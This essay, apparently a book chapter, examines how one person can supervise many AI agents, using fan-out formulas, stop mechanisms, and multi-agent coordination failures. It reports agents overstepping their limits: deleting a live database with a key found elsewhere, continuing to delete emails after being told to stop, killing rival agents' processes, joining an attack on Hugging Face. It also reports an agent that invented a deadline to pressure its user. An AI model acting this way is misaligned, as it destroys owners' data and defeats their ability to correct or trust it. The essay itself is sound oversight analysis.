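Some actions take effect at once, so a later review can't stop them. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use to manage their bookings. The founder, Jeremy Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was doing a routine job in a test copy of the company's system when it ran into a problem with a login credential. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, and searched for a key that would let it do so. It found one in an unrelated file and sent a single command, which deleted the live data and the backups in the same volume in nine seconds.

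Crane told Aquino that he was watching from his computer at the time. Texts then began to arrive because systems were going down, and he wondered what had just happened. He contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which is quick for a person, but the deletion had been over for most of that time.

A person could have stepped in at other points, the earliest being when Crane created the key. He wanted it for managing web addresses and didn't know it could also delete data. He complains that Railway's keys can't be limited to one purpose. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says narrower keys existed but concedes that the process of creating a key didn't make the right choice obvious. A search of the company's files for powerful keys might have found the problem before the agent did.

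The next chance to intervene was the command itself, which Railway carried out without asking anyone to confirm. Crane thinks such actions should require a confirmation that an agent can't give, such as a text message to the owner. This would probably have saved his data, but only if the message had explained what was about to happen. The command identified the volume by a string of letters and numbers, so a prompt that only displayed the command would not have told Crane that this was his live database.

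The last chance to limit the harm came after the deletion. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion sent by a program took effect immediately. With the 48-hour delay, Crane's ten minutes would have been enough. Railway has since applied the delay to both. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway also turned out to have separate backups, and that it restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane. By then, PocketOS's customers had spent a Saturday reconstructing bookings from payment records and emails while people arrived to collect their cars.

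When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it listed the safety rules it had broken. The list is poor evidence of what caused the deletion, since a model can produce a plausible confession that isn't true. The rule that the agent quoted forbade destructive commands in git, the program that keeps earlier versions of code. Deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, so the rule, read literally, didn't cover the deletion.

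In another case, the owner noticed in time but couldn't stop the agent remotely. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes how Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she agreed. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the agent apparently lost the instruction to wait when it condensed its working memory. It began deleting emails and carried on when Yue told it to stop. She couldn't halt it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

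Yue had written a clear instruction, noticed the failure while it was happening and knew what she wanted to do about it, but she had no stop button within reach. Cutting off an agent's access to the mailbox works even if the agent ignores a message asking it to stop. Refusing a single action can also fail, because the agent may be able to reach the same result in another way. *Let the Agent Do It?* raises the question of what "deny" means in that case. If Ruth won't let an agent open a file of passwords, she probably also doesn't want it to find the passwords somewhere else.

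Ruth can test how quickly she can stop an agent before she needs to. She could set an email agent to relabel old messages, go out for lunch and try to stop it from her phone. Suppose she needs four minutes to stop it after noticing a problem. If her company holds outgoing mail for an hour, she can stop a bad letter as long as somebody checks the waiting mail at least every 56 minutes. On a three-hour flight, she would need a longer delay or another person to check.

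## How many agents one person can supervise

Ruth's four minutes were for stopping one agent while she had nothing else to deal with. She has eleven others, and while she deals with one of them, the rest either wait for her or continue unsupervised. Roboticists ran into the same problem when they wanted one person to operate several robots. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* uses its title term for the number of robots one user can operate at once, and the term applies equally well to agents.

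### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, explain the idea with a very simple robot. It drives in whatever compass direction the user gives it until it meets a tree or a rock, and then it stops and waits. The time for which the user can ignore it is its neglect time, NT. The time the user needs to get it going again is the interaction time, IT. Each robot therefore takes up a share IT/(NT + IT) of the user's time, and if all the robots are alike, the number that fit is

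FO = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

Suppose each of Ruth's agents works usefully for 12 minutes after she instructs it, and each instruction takes her 3 minutes. Her fan-out is 12/3 + 1 = 5. She instructs all five agents in 15 minutes and returns to the first just as it runs out of work.

If Ruth runs all twelve agents, a round takes 36 minutes. In each round, an agent works for 12 minutes, needs Ruth's attention for 3 and waits for 21, so twelve agents do only as much work as five. Olsen and Goodrich call this the performance plateau and use it to measure fan-out, by adding robots until the team stops getting more done. This method also estimates interaction time better than a stopwatch does, because most of that time is spent thinking, and an observer can't tell whether an operator is thinking about a robot or daydreaming. If a fifth agent added nothing, Ruth's true interaction time would be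 12/(4 − 1) = 4 minutes.

To keep twelve agents busy with 3-minute instructions, each would have to work alone for 33 minutes. But a longer neglect time can require more interaction time. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic. It might run unattended for a long time, but writing the instructions could take so long that the user gains nothing. If Ruth spent half an hour on instructions that let an agent work for two hours, her fan-out would still be 5.

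### Waiting for someone to notice

The formula assumes that Ruth turns to each agent the moment it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add a waiting time, WT:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

With one minute of waiting per interaction, Ruth's fan-out falls to 12/(3 + 1) + 1 = 4. An agent may wait because she is busy with another one, or because she hasn't noticed that it needs her. The formula counts both kinds of waiting as time she spends. This is reasonable when she is idle because she hasn't noticed a request, but it underestimates how many agents she can supervise when she is busy with another agent, so 4 is a cautious figure.

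Cummings and Mitchell tested their version with 12 people, most of whom had military or flying experience. Each supervised four simulated drones that had to destroy a set of targets. The drones flew themselves, and the operator changed their plans when something unexpected happened. Waiting time averaged 35 seconds in a queue and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed the problem. For the busier sessions, including waiting times in the formula lowered predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped.

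The smallest fall came with software that armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. So even operators with very little routine work lost over a third of their predicted capacity. A fall of 36% to 67% would leave Ruth with at most three agents. But only three people used each version of the software, so the experiment is better evidence that inattention matters than of how much it matters.

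Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Ruth is busy all the time with five agents, 80% of the time with four (12 minutes in every 15), and 60% with three, so the 70% threshold also limits her to three.

### What the averages hide

If all five agents stop at ten o'clock, the last one waits until 10:12. Agents often have to wait because requests come in bunches with gaps between them. If the working and interaction times vary at random around 12 and 3 minutes, a standard queueing calculation gives an average wait of nearly four minutes, even though Ruth has nothing to do for a fifth of the time.

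The formula also gives every interaction the same weight. An agent waiting for an answer loses the same few minutes of work whether it asked which hotel to book or whether to delete a customer database, but Ruth could lose far more from a mistake about the database.

A supervisor also needs time to recall what each agent is doing. Olsen and Goodrich divide an interaction into choosing a robot, grasping its situation, planning what it should do and putting that plan into commands. They think that grasping the situation probably limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots are, and that it takes longer as the number of robots grows. Having different kinds of robots makes this harder, because the user also has to recall what each kind can do. Ruth's agents are of different kinds too. One developer interviewed for *ParallelPilot* could focus on the details in one window,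 but on returning to an earlier window could neither remember nor find what they had told the agent there.

The most serious difficulty is with neglect time itself. The simple robot stops when it hits a tree, so its user can see that it needs help. But Olsen and Goodrich warn that a robot can also race towards its target and into a dead end, looking effective all the way. A language-model agent that has misread its instructions can look effective in much the same way. Ruth's 12 minutes measure how long an agent stays busy. She has to check its work to find out how long it stays correct, and if she trusts it too much, she will overestimate its neglect time.

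### One person and a hundred robots

One person can supervise 100 robots, according to *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023), far more than the handful of agents that the evidence above suggests. In the final field exercise of a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one commander deployed a mixed swarm of 100 robots at an Army urban training site. The team estimated the commander's workload from measurements across twelve shifts, according to *One person can supervise 'swarm' of 100 unmanned autonomous vehicles* (2024). The estimate often crossed the overload threshold, but the commander completed the missions. Adams says in Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that the overload lasted only a few minutes at a time.

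The commander directed the swarm by picking a "play", as a quarterback does in American football, and making small adjustments to it. Adams told Oregon State University, where she works, that nobody could drive that many vehicles. The commander decided what the swarm was trying to do but had little control over how any one robot did it. The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person* describes the virtual-reality display through which the commander gave these directions. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey of earlier research, found that workload can stay constant as a swarm grows if people direct the group rather than its individual members.

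ZME Science reports that the overload often came from having to devise new tactics or reassign tasks, more than from the number of robots. At these moments, a ready-made play no longer fitted. Other people may also work alongside a single commander. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a team in the same programme that divided the human work into five roles, including an operator, an engineer who looked after the health of the swarm, and support staff in the field.

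Ruth could use the same approach, with one command that pauses all purchases and another that holds all outgoing mail. Neither would take longer with fifty agents than with five. But the figure of 100 doesn't apply to her office. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) distinguishes systems that carry out a policy somebody designed beforehand from agents that generate their own course of action. A play is closer to the first. When Ruth tells five coding agents to fix five faults, she doesn't know what steps they will take. The vehicles in these swarms were also fairly cheap, and a mission can continue after losing a few, whereas losing a few clients might put Ruth's company out of business.

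### Six hours of agent work to one of human work

Some of the most detailed figures on language-model agents come from Anthropic, a company that makes them. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 the agents its employees ran interactively worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary that sets out the study's methods.

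The researchers counted subagents' hours and assumed that every employee works 40 hours a week, so the ratio doesn't mean that each employee supervised six agents. On a busy afternoon, Ruth's ratio might be 30 to 1, although she has instructed only twelve of the thirty agents.

*‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also reports that agents in interactive sessions spent about 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person. On Ruth's figures of 12 and 3 minutes, she would have to run 25 agents to keep them waiting that long, though some of the waiting may come from people leaving a session open while they go to a meeting. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) notes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An agent that waits for an answer delays the work, but one that carries on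 with a wrong guess may do much more harm, so Ruth should not treat every idle minute as waste.

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long an employee would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week, at 250 words a minute:

| Department | Hours of reading per week |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

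A person can't read as fast as even a single agent writes. *ParallelPilot* cites measurements in which coding agents produced about 34 to 47 tokens a second, and adults read about five. If an agent ran for all 168 hours of a week, an engineer who did nothing but read for 40 of them would get through less than a tenth of its output.

Employees respond by putting more effort into managing agents. This meta-work, as the study calls it, includes writing reusable instructions, planning and reviewing the work of other agents, and building dashboards. It rose from 10% to 22% of interactive sessions, and Hochstein gives 29% for the infrastructure group, the highest of any group. These percentages come from a classifier run on one-line summaries of 2,000 chats. Because they count sessions, they don't measure how much of a person's day meta-work takes.

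There is some evidence that agents' work can be sound even when nobody reads it. The researchers compared code that agents had written with code that the same person had written by hand, in the same month and the same part of the project, and found no difference in how often anyone later deleted or reverted it. This is reassuring about ordinary faults, but people revert code when they discover something wrong with it, and they will discover less if they read less. Anthropic sells the agents and has not released the data, so nobody outside the company can repeat the analysis.

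### More work done, no clear gain in control

Developers who already run agents in parallel keep the number small. *ParallelPilot* interviewed 14 of them, all at one research organisation. Eight usually ran three sessions at once, and most of the others ran between two and four. Nearly all had peaked at between three and eight, though one had sent small, separate jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud. These numbers are close to what the formula gives for Ruth once it allows for waiting. The developers most consistently missed errors and requests for clarification, the two signals that called for an immediate response.

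*ParallelPilot* also reports a controlled experiment in which sixteen developers did matched coding tasks, once with their usual set-up and once with the paper's coordination tool. With the tool, they completed tickets (small assigned jobs) 63% faster and ran an average of one more agent at the busiest moment. They said keeping track took less effort, and 14 of the 16 preferred the tool.

But the 16 participants did not feel significantly more in control, or significantly more successful when they tried to redirect an agent. A sample that small was enough to show a large gain in output, but it could have missed a modest improvement in control. The experiment also asked people how much control they felt they had and did not measure how much they actually had. A tool can evidently help a person keep more agents working without greatly improving the person's ability to steer them.

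### Four ways to raise the number, and what each one hides

Someone with many agents has to decide which to look at next. Olsen and Goodrich compare this to a security guard with many cameras. A monitor that shows each camera in turn saves the guard the effort of choosing, but a quick intruder will slip past. If the guard chooses, each choice takes longer as the number of cameras grows. Ranking the cameras, for instance by how much movement they show, makes choosing easier, but on a windy night the top camera may only show trees waving. Similarly, if robots are ranked by lack of progress, one with a broken wheel stays at the top of the list even though the user ought to abandon it.

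Agents are bad at signaling how urgent their requests are. An engineer quoted by Hochstein compares them to children, one of whom is as alarmed about an unopened juice box as another is about a cut finger. Hochstein thinks the agents can't judge when to interrupt because they have no good model of what the engineer is doing. Some Anthropic employees have built an agent to sort the other agents' requests.

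Even a good ranking can mislead its user. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, one version of the software highlighted periods when several drones would need attention and recommended ways to spread out the work. The operators became fixated on improving the schedule and lost track of the drones. People may also ignore warnings. *ParallelPilot* cites an experiment with over 100 developers in which 56% accepted malicious code even when the screen displayed an explicit warning.

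Ranking requests by urgency misses the agent that never asks for anything. The agent that kept turning the professor's students away was confident, fast and free of errors, so it would not have appeared on any list of urgent requests. Ruth can guard against this by making some of her checks at random. If she makes 20 checks a day and picks the agent at random for four of them, each of her twelve agents gets a random check about every three days.

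Control-room displays address the same problem by showing everything at once. Ten of the 14 developers had arranged their screens to show every session, but each window shrank as they added more, and details were easy to miss. *ParallelPilot*'s dashboard replaces the windows with one card per task, which is blue while the agent runs, yellow when it needs attention and green when it reports that it has finished. Ruth could scan twelve such cards in a few seconds, but she would no longer see the work itself, and a running agent's card would be blue even if the agent was doing the wrong thing.

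A summary restores some of the content. *ParallelPilot* keeps the full record of each session, a medium-length account of changes and decisions, and a line or two for quick tracking. If summaries were a hundredth as long, an Anthropic engineer's 424 hours of reading would shrink to about four. But a model would have chosen what to keep, and it might well have left out the headsets' return terms. *ParallelPilot* recommends giving people a quick way to get from the summary to the code, which helps if something in the summary has already made them suspicious.

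Finally, Ruth could put an agent in charge of the others and talk only to that one. Anthropic employees already have agents review other agents' output and give them performance reviews, and automatic reviewers can handle most routine approvals without a person. If each managing agent can supervise five others, and Ruth can supervise five managers, she could in theory have 25 agents working under those managers.

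Ruth would then stop seeing the agents' questions. Her purchasing agent's weekly question about milk was a nuisance, but she learned from it that her rule about returns was too broad. A manager might have approved the milk, or told the agent to stop buying it, and Ruth would have gone on believing that her rule was sensible. The drone teams gave the comparable jobs to people, who could walk over and tell the commander that the plan wasn't working.

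### Keeping agents busy and keeping them under control

The same formula can describe control if interaction time means the time Ruth needs to check an agent's work properly, and neglect time means how long the agent can go wrong before the damage becomes hard to repair.

The two versions can give very different answers. Suppose an agent needs input from Ruth every 12 minutes and a quick reply takes her one minute. Suppose also that a mistake becomes serious after about 12 minutes. She can keep 12/1 + 1 = 13 agents busy. If a proper check takes four minutes, roughly what people spent on each answer in the last Magentic-UI study, she can keep 12/4 + 1 = 4 under control. With twelve agents, she will feel she is coping because all of them are working and none waits long for a reply.

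Better replies won't close this gap, but hard limits on the agents can narrow it by letting the supervisor safely look away for longer. A coding agent working in a sandbox can make mistakes all day and damage only a copy. If an email agent holds each message for an hour before sending it, the supervisor has that hour to catch a mistake.

Ruth's agents differ too much for a single fan-out to be useful, but she can add up the time each one needs. Suppose she checks the held mail of her three email agents every hour, for five minutes each, which takes two hours of an eight-hour day. She also reviews each of the five coding agents for 20 minutes a day, and each of the four that buy and book for ten. The total is 4 hours and 20 minutes, or 54% of the day. That is well below the 70% at which operators start to do worse, so someone with no other job could keep all twelve under control. But Ruth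 also has a company to run. If she can spare two hours a day, she can supervise only the email agents, and she needs either another person with time to check the other nine or fewer agents.

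## Whether control over each agent adds up to control over all of them

Suppose Ruth finds a colleague with time to check the other nine agents, and all twelve now follow their objectives exactly. Together they can still produce results she doesn't want.

Suppose the company account has $1,500 left for the month. A purchasing agent checks the balance and orders a $900 printer. A minute later, before the payment appears, a booking agent checks the same balance and buys $800 worth of flights. Both agents stayed within their own limits and checked the balance before spending, but together they spent $200 more than the account held. If Ruth read their traces separately, she would find nothing wrong with either.

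Agents can also undo each other's work. One coding agent has to make the checkout page load faster, so it removes some code that records what customers click. Another has to give the support staff those records, so it puts the code back. If each round takes half an hour and costs $6, they can repeat this 24 times in a twelve-hour night, costing Ruth $144 and leaving the page unchanged.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment inspired by behaviour the company had seen in real use. Three copies of the same model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and at first none had any information about the others. According to Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026), the agents concluded that rivals were interfering on purpose and began killing each other's processes.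 The three jobs were incompatible, so the agents could not have completed them all even if each had obeyed its instructions perfectly.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure. Miscoordination happens when agents with compatible goals get in each other's way, as with the printer and the flights. Conflict happens when their goals clash. Collusion happens when agents cooperate in a way that harms someone else, such as by fixing prices. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced the work, points out that developers still test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact.

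Groups of agents can do very well when their tasks are nearly independent. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese digest of Anthropic's study, describes 45 agents that shared a forum while looking for security flaws in 15 software projects. They found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. But the group used about four times as much computation and searched more code. Where both searched the same code, they used about the same amount of computation per flaw. Ruth's agents share an account, a codebase and a set of clients, so their tasks are much less independent.

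### Lost instructions and unshared facts

An instruction can lose part of its meaning each time one agent passes it to another, so even fairly reliable handoffs become unreliable when repeated. Ruth requires equipment orders above $200 to be returnable. Her purchasing agent tells a subagent to find ten headsets for under $65 each by Friday, and the subagent tells another to compare two sellers on price. Neither message mentions returns. If each handoff preserved a given condition 90% of the time, a hypothetical figure, the condition would survive three handoffs 73% of the time. If Ruth had five such conditions, each lost or kept independently, all five would survive only 21% of the time.

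Cemri and colleagues studied how seven popular frameworks for running several agents performed on more than 200 tasks. According to the summary in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), about 42% of the failures came from how people had specified or designed the system, for example by leaving roles unclear. Another 37% came from misalignment between agents, which includes conflicting assumptions and failures to pass on context. The rest came from poor checking or from stopping at the wrong time. *ToMAS* (2026) adds that written roles and procedures reduce the design failures, but that misalignment between agents persists. These shares don't measure how often a handoff fails.

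Agents may also fail to ask for facts that another agent has. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) tested pairs of agents on tasks that one agent could have solved alone, so any loss in performance came from coordination. The pairs failed to establish what each agent knew, ask for what was missing, use the answers, or check a partner's result. A simple fix helped, which suggests that the models already had the ability. However, *Beyond the Leaderboard* reports that the failures Cemri and colleagues found needed deeper changes than new prompts. The results may differ because two agents sharing one small puzzle are easier to fix than a whole system.

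Discussion among agents is not a dependable remedy. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) had teams of agents debate questions in areas such as medicine, finance and coding, and 49% of the 7,300 runs ended with a wrong answer. That rate depends on the difficulty of the questions and on the models, some of which were small, so Ruth shouldn't expect the same rate in her office. Reasoning errors were equally common in failed and successful debates, at 35%, but agents stuck to a wrong framing of the question in 60% of failed debates and only 8% of successful ones.

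Teams of seven agents failed about as often as teams of three, and they suppressed correct minority answers more often. Letting agents look things up cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. If Ruth's agents keep getting something wrong, giving them a reliable source will probably help more than adding another agent.

### The same mistake at the same time

Suppose each of Ruth's five coding agents has a 2% chance on any day of misreading the manual for a new piece of software. If their errors are independent, two or more will make this mistake on the same day about once every 260 days. If they all run on one model and always err together, all five will make it once every 50 days. The average number of mistakes is the same in both cases. But when the agents err together, Ruth has no unaffected agent to do the repairs, and agreement among the five is no evidence that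 they read the manual correctly.

Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. Pitre and colleagues found that teams built from a single model had more trouble recovering from errors than mixed teams, but had fewer communication failures. So Ruth might reduce shared blind spots by using several models, but her agents might then misunderstand each other more often.

Identical choices can also cause trouble when none of them is a mistake. 冷眸 reports that agents built on the same model made very similar key decisions in Anthropic's experiments, and that this caused congestion. A supplier may be the best choice for Ruth's agent, but if hundreds of companies' agents choose it in the same minute, most will find it out of stock.

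### Agents that react to one another

Feedback between agents can turn a small excess into a large one, even when each agent follows a sensible rule. Suppose one of Ruth's agents forecasts how much paper the office needs from the previous month's order, and another orders 20% more than the forecast to be safe. The first agent then counts the extra paper as part of what the office needs. After six months, the order is about three times its original size (1.2⁶ ≈ 3), although nobody is printing more.

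*Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) simulated an economy of small businesses run by agents. Ordinary coordination failures often bankrupted the businesses. The pressure to recover losses could then lead agents to choose different tools, and some of those choices were harmful. So a failure between agents can cause one of them to misbehave, and someone who looked only at that agent would miss the cause.

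Harmful behaviour can spread through messages too. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* describes an earlier test in which one malicious message passed through a network of agents, and agents disclosed private data before forwarding the message. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Business Scores Rose as AI Teams' Ethics Lagged* (2026) reports an estimate by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board. Roughly 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

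### When agents trade for their owners

Ruth cannot set the objectives of other people's agents, but her own agents increasingly have to deal with them. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which agents for up to 100 customers looked for restaurants or contractors among agents for up to 300 businesses. A purchase was worth twice the average price to the customer if it met all her requirements, and nothing otherwise. If the average was $20, a customer gained $22 from a suitable meal at $18 but lost $15 on a $15 meal at a restaurant without the parking she had asked for.

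When the search gave agents the three best matches, some models came close to the best possible result. Increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 cut customers' total gains by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Agents also strongly favoured the first offer to arrive, accepting it in 60% to 100% of cases in the test and almost never taking the third. A business in such a market therefore gains more from answering quickly than from lowering its price.

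Newer models also bargained badly in Microsoft's benchmark, published in May 2026. Suppose Ruth would pay up to $1,000 for a printer and the seller would accept as little as $600. The benchmark scores a price of $600 as 1 and a price of $1,000 as 0, so a deal at $960 scores 0.1. All four models completed nearly every purchase, but their average scores were close to zero. GPT-4.1 neither gathered information nor bargained properly in 95% of purchases. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash bargained diligently but still got poor results about 90% of the time. Explicit instructions to fight for the user raised some models' scores but didn't close the gap.

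In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then traded real belongings on their behalf without consulting them again. In the market whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran three parallel markets. In two of these, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5, the stronger model that represented everyone in the other two markets.

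The stronger model got better terms. For the same item, it charged $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in markets where the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference, so the choice of model affected the results more than the owners did.

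### Whether the owners noticed

The people Haiku represented don't seem to have noticed. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight participants had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and compared the results without knowing which was which. Seventeen preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance.

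This suggests that satisfaction is a poor test of whether an agent got good terms, though it doesn't prove that people can't tell a good agent from a bad one. The participants were comparing bundles of different goods, and someone may reasonably prefer a cheerful painting to a better price on a lamp. Ruth would see only that the $960 printer cost less than her limit, since she doesn't know what the seller would have accepted. If her agents spend $1,500 a month and pay 10% too much, she loses $1,800 a year even though no order looks wrong. She could find out by having a different model, or Tom, seek competing quotes for a few orders each month.

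An agent may also know too little about its owner. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees talked to Claude about their reading for about five minutes, and agents then traded books for them. When employees and their agents each ranked ten books, they agreed on the order of 61% of the pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. Anthropic found that the market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about their owners, rather than because they traded badly.

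Asking the owner before closing a deal would help if the agent asks honestly. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) describes an agent that invented a two-minute deadline and threatened to finalise a deal unless its user objected in time. The user had a chance to refuse, but the agent had distorted the choice.

### Losing influence gradually

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extend the worry to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to human interests. This can happen without anyone losing control of a particular system. Each company saves money by delegating to agents, and companies that refuse fall behind. The losses also reinforce one another,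 because people who matter less to the economy have less political power to protect themselves.

Ruth might welcome each step, because her own agents and her clients' agents save her time. But once her clients' agents choose software suppliers by price and response time, neither she nor anyone else in her position can win back a client over lunch anymore.

There is some evidence for an early part of this process, in which people still formally make the decisions but agents shape them. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with Claude Code. At certain points the agent favoured an option that the researchers had assigned at random, and the analysts chose it 86% of the time. More than one option is often reasonable, so an analyst who defers to the agent may not be making a mistake. But if thousands of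 analysts use one model, the options it favours can skew a whole profession's conclusions. The experiment doesn't show that institutions would stop responding to people.

One reply is that competition will keep agents loyal. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect companies to compete to design and run agents, and users should leave those that serve them badly. This works only if users can recognise bad service, which the people in Project Deal apparently could not. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition also pushes companies to replace people, so loyal agents would not completely answer their argument.

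Others look to the law, which can hold people and companies responsible whatever software they use. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian case in which an airline argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and lost. Liability gives a customer a remedy against a particular company, but protecting people's influence over the economy as a whole would take new legislation. Kulveit and colleagues worry that governments too might come to depend less on their citizens.

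Agents could strengthen people who now bargain badly. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer might have an agent that negotiates as well as her landlord's. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained small models, which are cheap to run, to bargain for their users. After training, 78% of the buyers' opening offers were below their target price, up from 3%. But when two agents haggle over one price, one owner's gain is the other's loss, so the benefits of equally good agents would largely cancel out. The tenant benefits if her agent improves more than the landlord's, and he can probably afford the better model.

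These replies make a slow loss of influence less likely, but they depend on conditions that don't hold automatically. People need affordable access to good agents, some way to compare results, and political power that doesn't rest on their economic usefulness.

### One budget and one record

Ruth can do more about her own agents. She can prevent the overdraft by giving them a shared budget of $1,500 and requiring each agent to reserve money before it orders anything. The software deducts the reserved amount at once. The printer leaves $600, so the booking agent's request for $800 fails, and it has to wait or ask Ruth. Dividing the money equally among the four agents that buy and book would also prevent the overdraft, but each would get $375, too little for either the printer or the flights. The shared budget extends Ye and Tan's conservation rule, which covers an agent and its subagents,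 to agents that have only their principal in common.

The software can keep total spending within the limit, but it can't judge whether the flights matter more than the printer. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai et al., 2026) tested agents that worked for different users but had to share a resource, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four simulated settings, the group did worse than a single agent serving everyone. When the agents shared a budget, a designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved the results. Ruth could therefore rank her purposes, or let one agent handle all spending. Using a single agent would mean fewer misunderstandings between agents, but that agent would need all the access the four now have between them.

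A shared record of commitments would include promises that involve no money, such as delivery dates, and list which agent is working on which files. The coding agents that kept undoing each other's work could have seen the conflict there before changing anything. But the record only helps if agents read it. Paliskara and colleagues found that blocking agents from placing a group order until they had read their messages rescued more failed orders than running the task again. Ruth could similarly have the software reject any change to a file that another agent has claimed.

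The record would need its own protection, because one false entry could mislead all twelve agents. Common message standards don't remove this risk. Zhu and Cai argue that these standards help different systems work together but don't make the delegation between them trustworthy.

### Responsibility and chains of delegation

Blycha and colleagues want every agent registered to an identifiable person or company, which goes further than a label showing which agent acted. They also ask who decides when one organisation's agents conflict. In Ruth's case, both the printer and the flights trace back to her, and neither agent broke a rule. The fault lay in the account they shared. Ruth should therefore record who is responsible for each agent and also name someone responsible for each thing the agents share, with the power to change how the agents use it.

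Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies supply the parts. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many hands" problem, because responsibility is split among those who develop and deploy an agent. They argue that requiring providers to disclose information does not adequately solve it. A log may show that Ruth's agent accepted a false delivery date from a supplier's agent, but not whether the date came from the model, the supplier's software or an instruction from the supplier's staff. Contracts between the companies could settle who pays in such cases and which records each side must keep.

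Ruth can also limit how far her agents delegate. With the invented 90% figure, cutting three handoffs to two raises the chance that all five conditions survive from 21% to 35%, which is still poor. Copying her conditions word for word into every subagent's instructions should help more, because no agent then has to decide which ones matter. Checks at each handoff can catch some of the remaining errors. With very short chains, though, more agents report directly to Ruth, who has only two hours a day for them.

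Arranging agents in a hierarchy doesn't guarantee better results either. Pitre and colleagues found that a hierarchy made teams switch back and forth between answers less often but did not reduce failures overall. Ruth could measure the loss in her own chains by reading the instructions that the last subagent received in each of 20 jobs and counting how many of her five conditions are still there. If the return policy keeps disappearing at the second handoff, she can have the payment software refuse any equipment order above $200 that doesn't include the policy.
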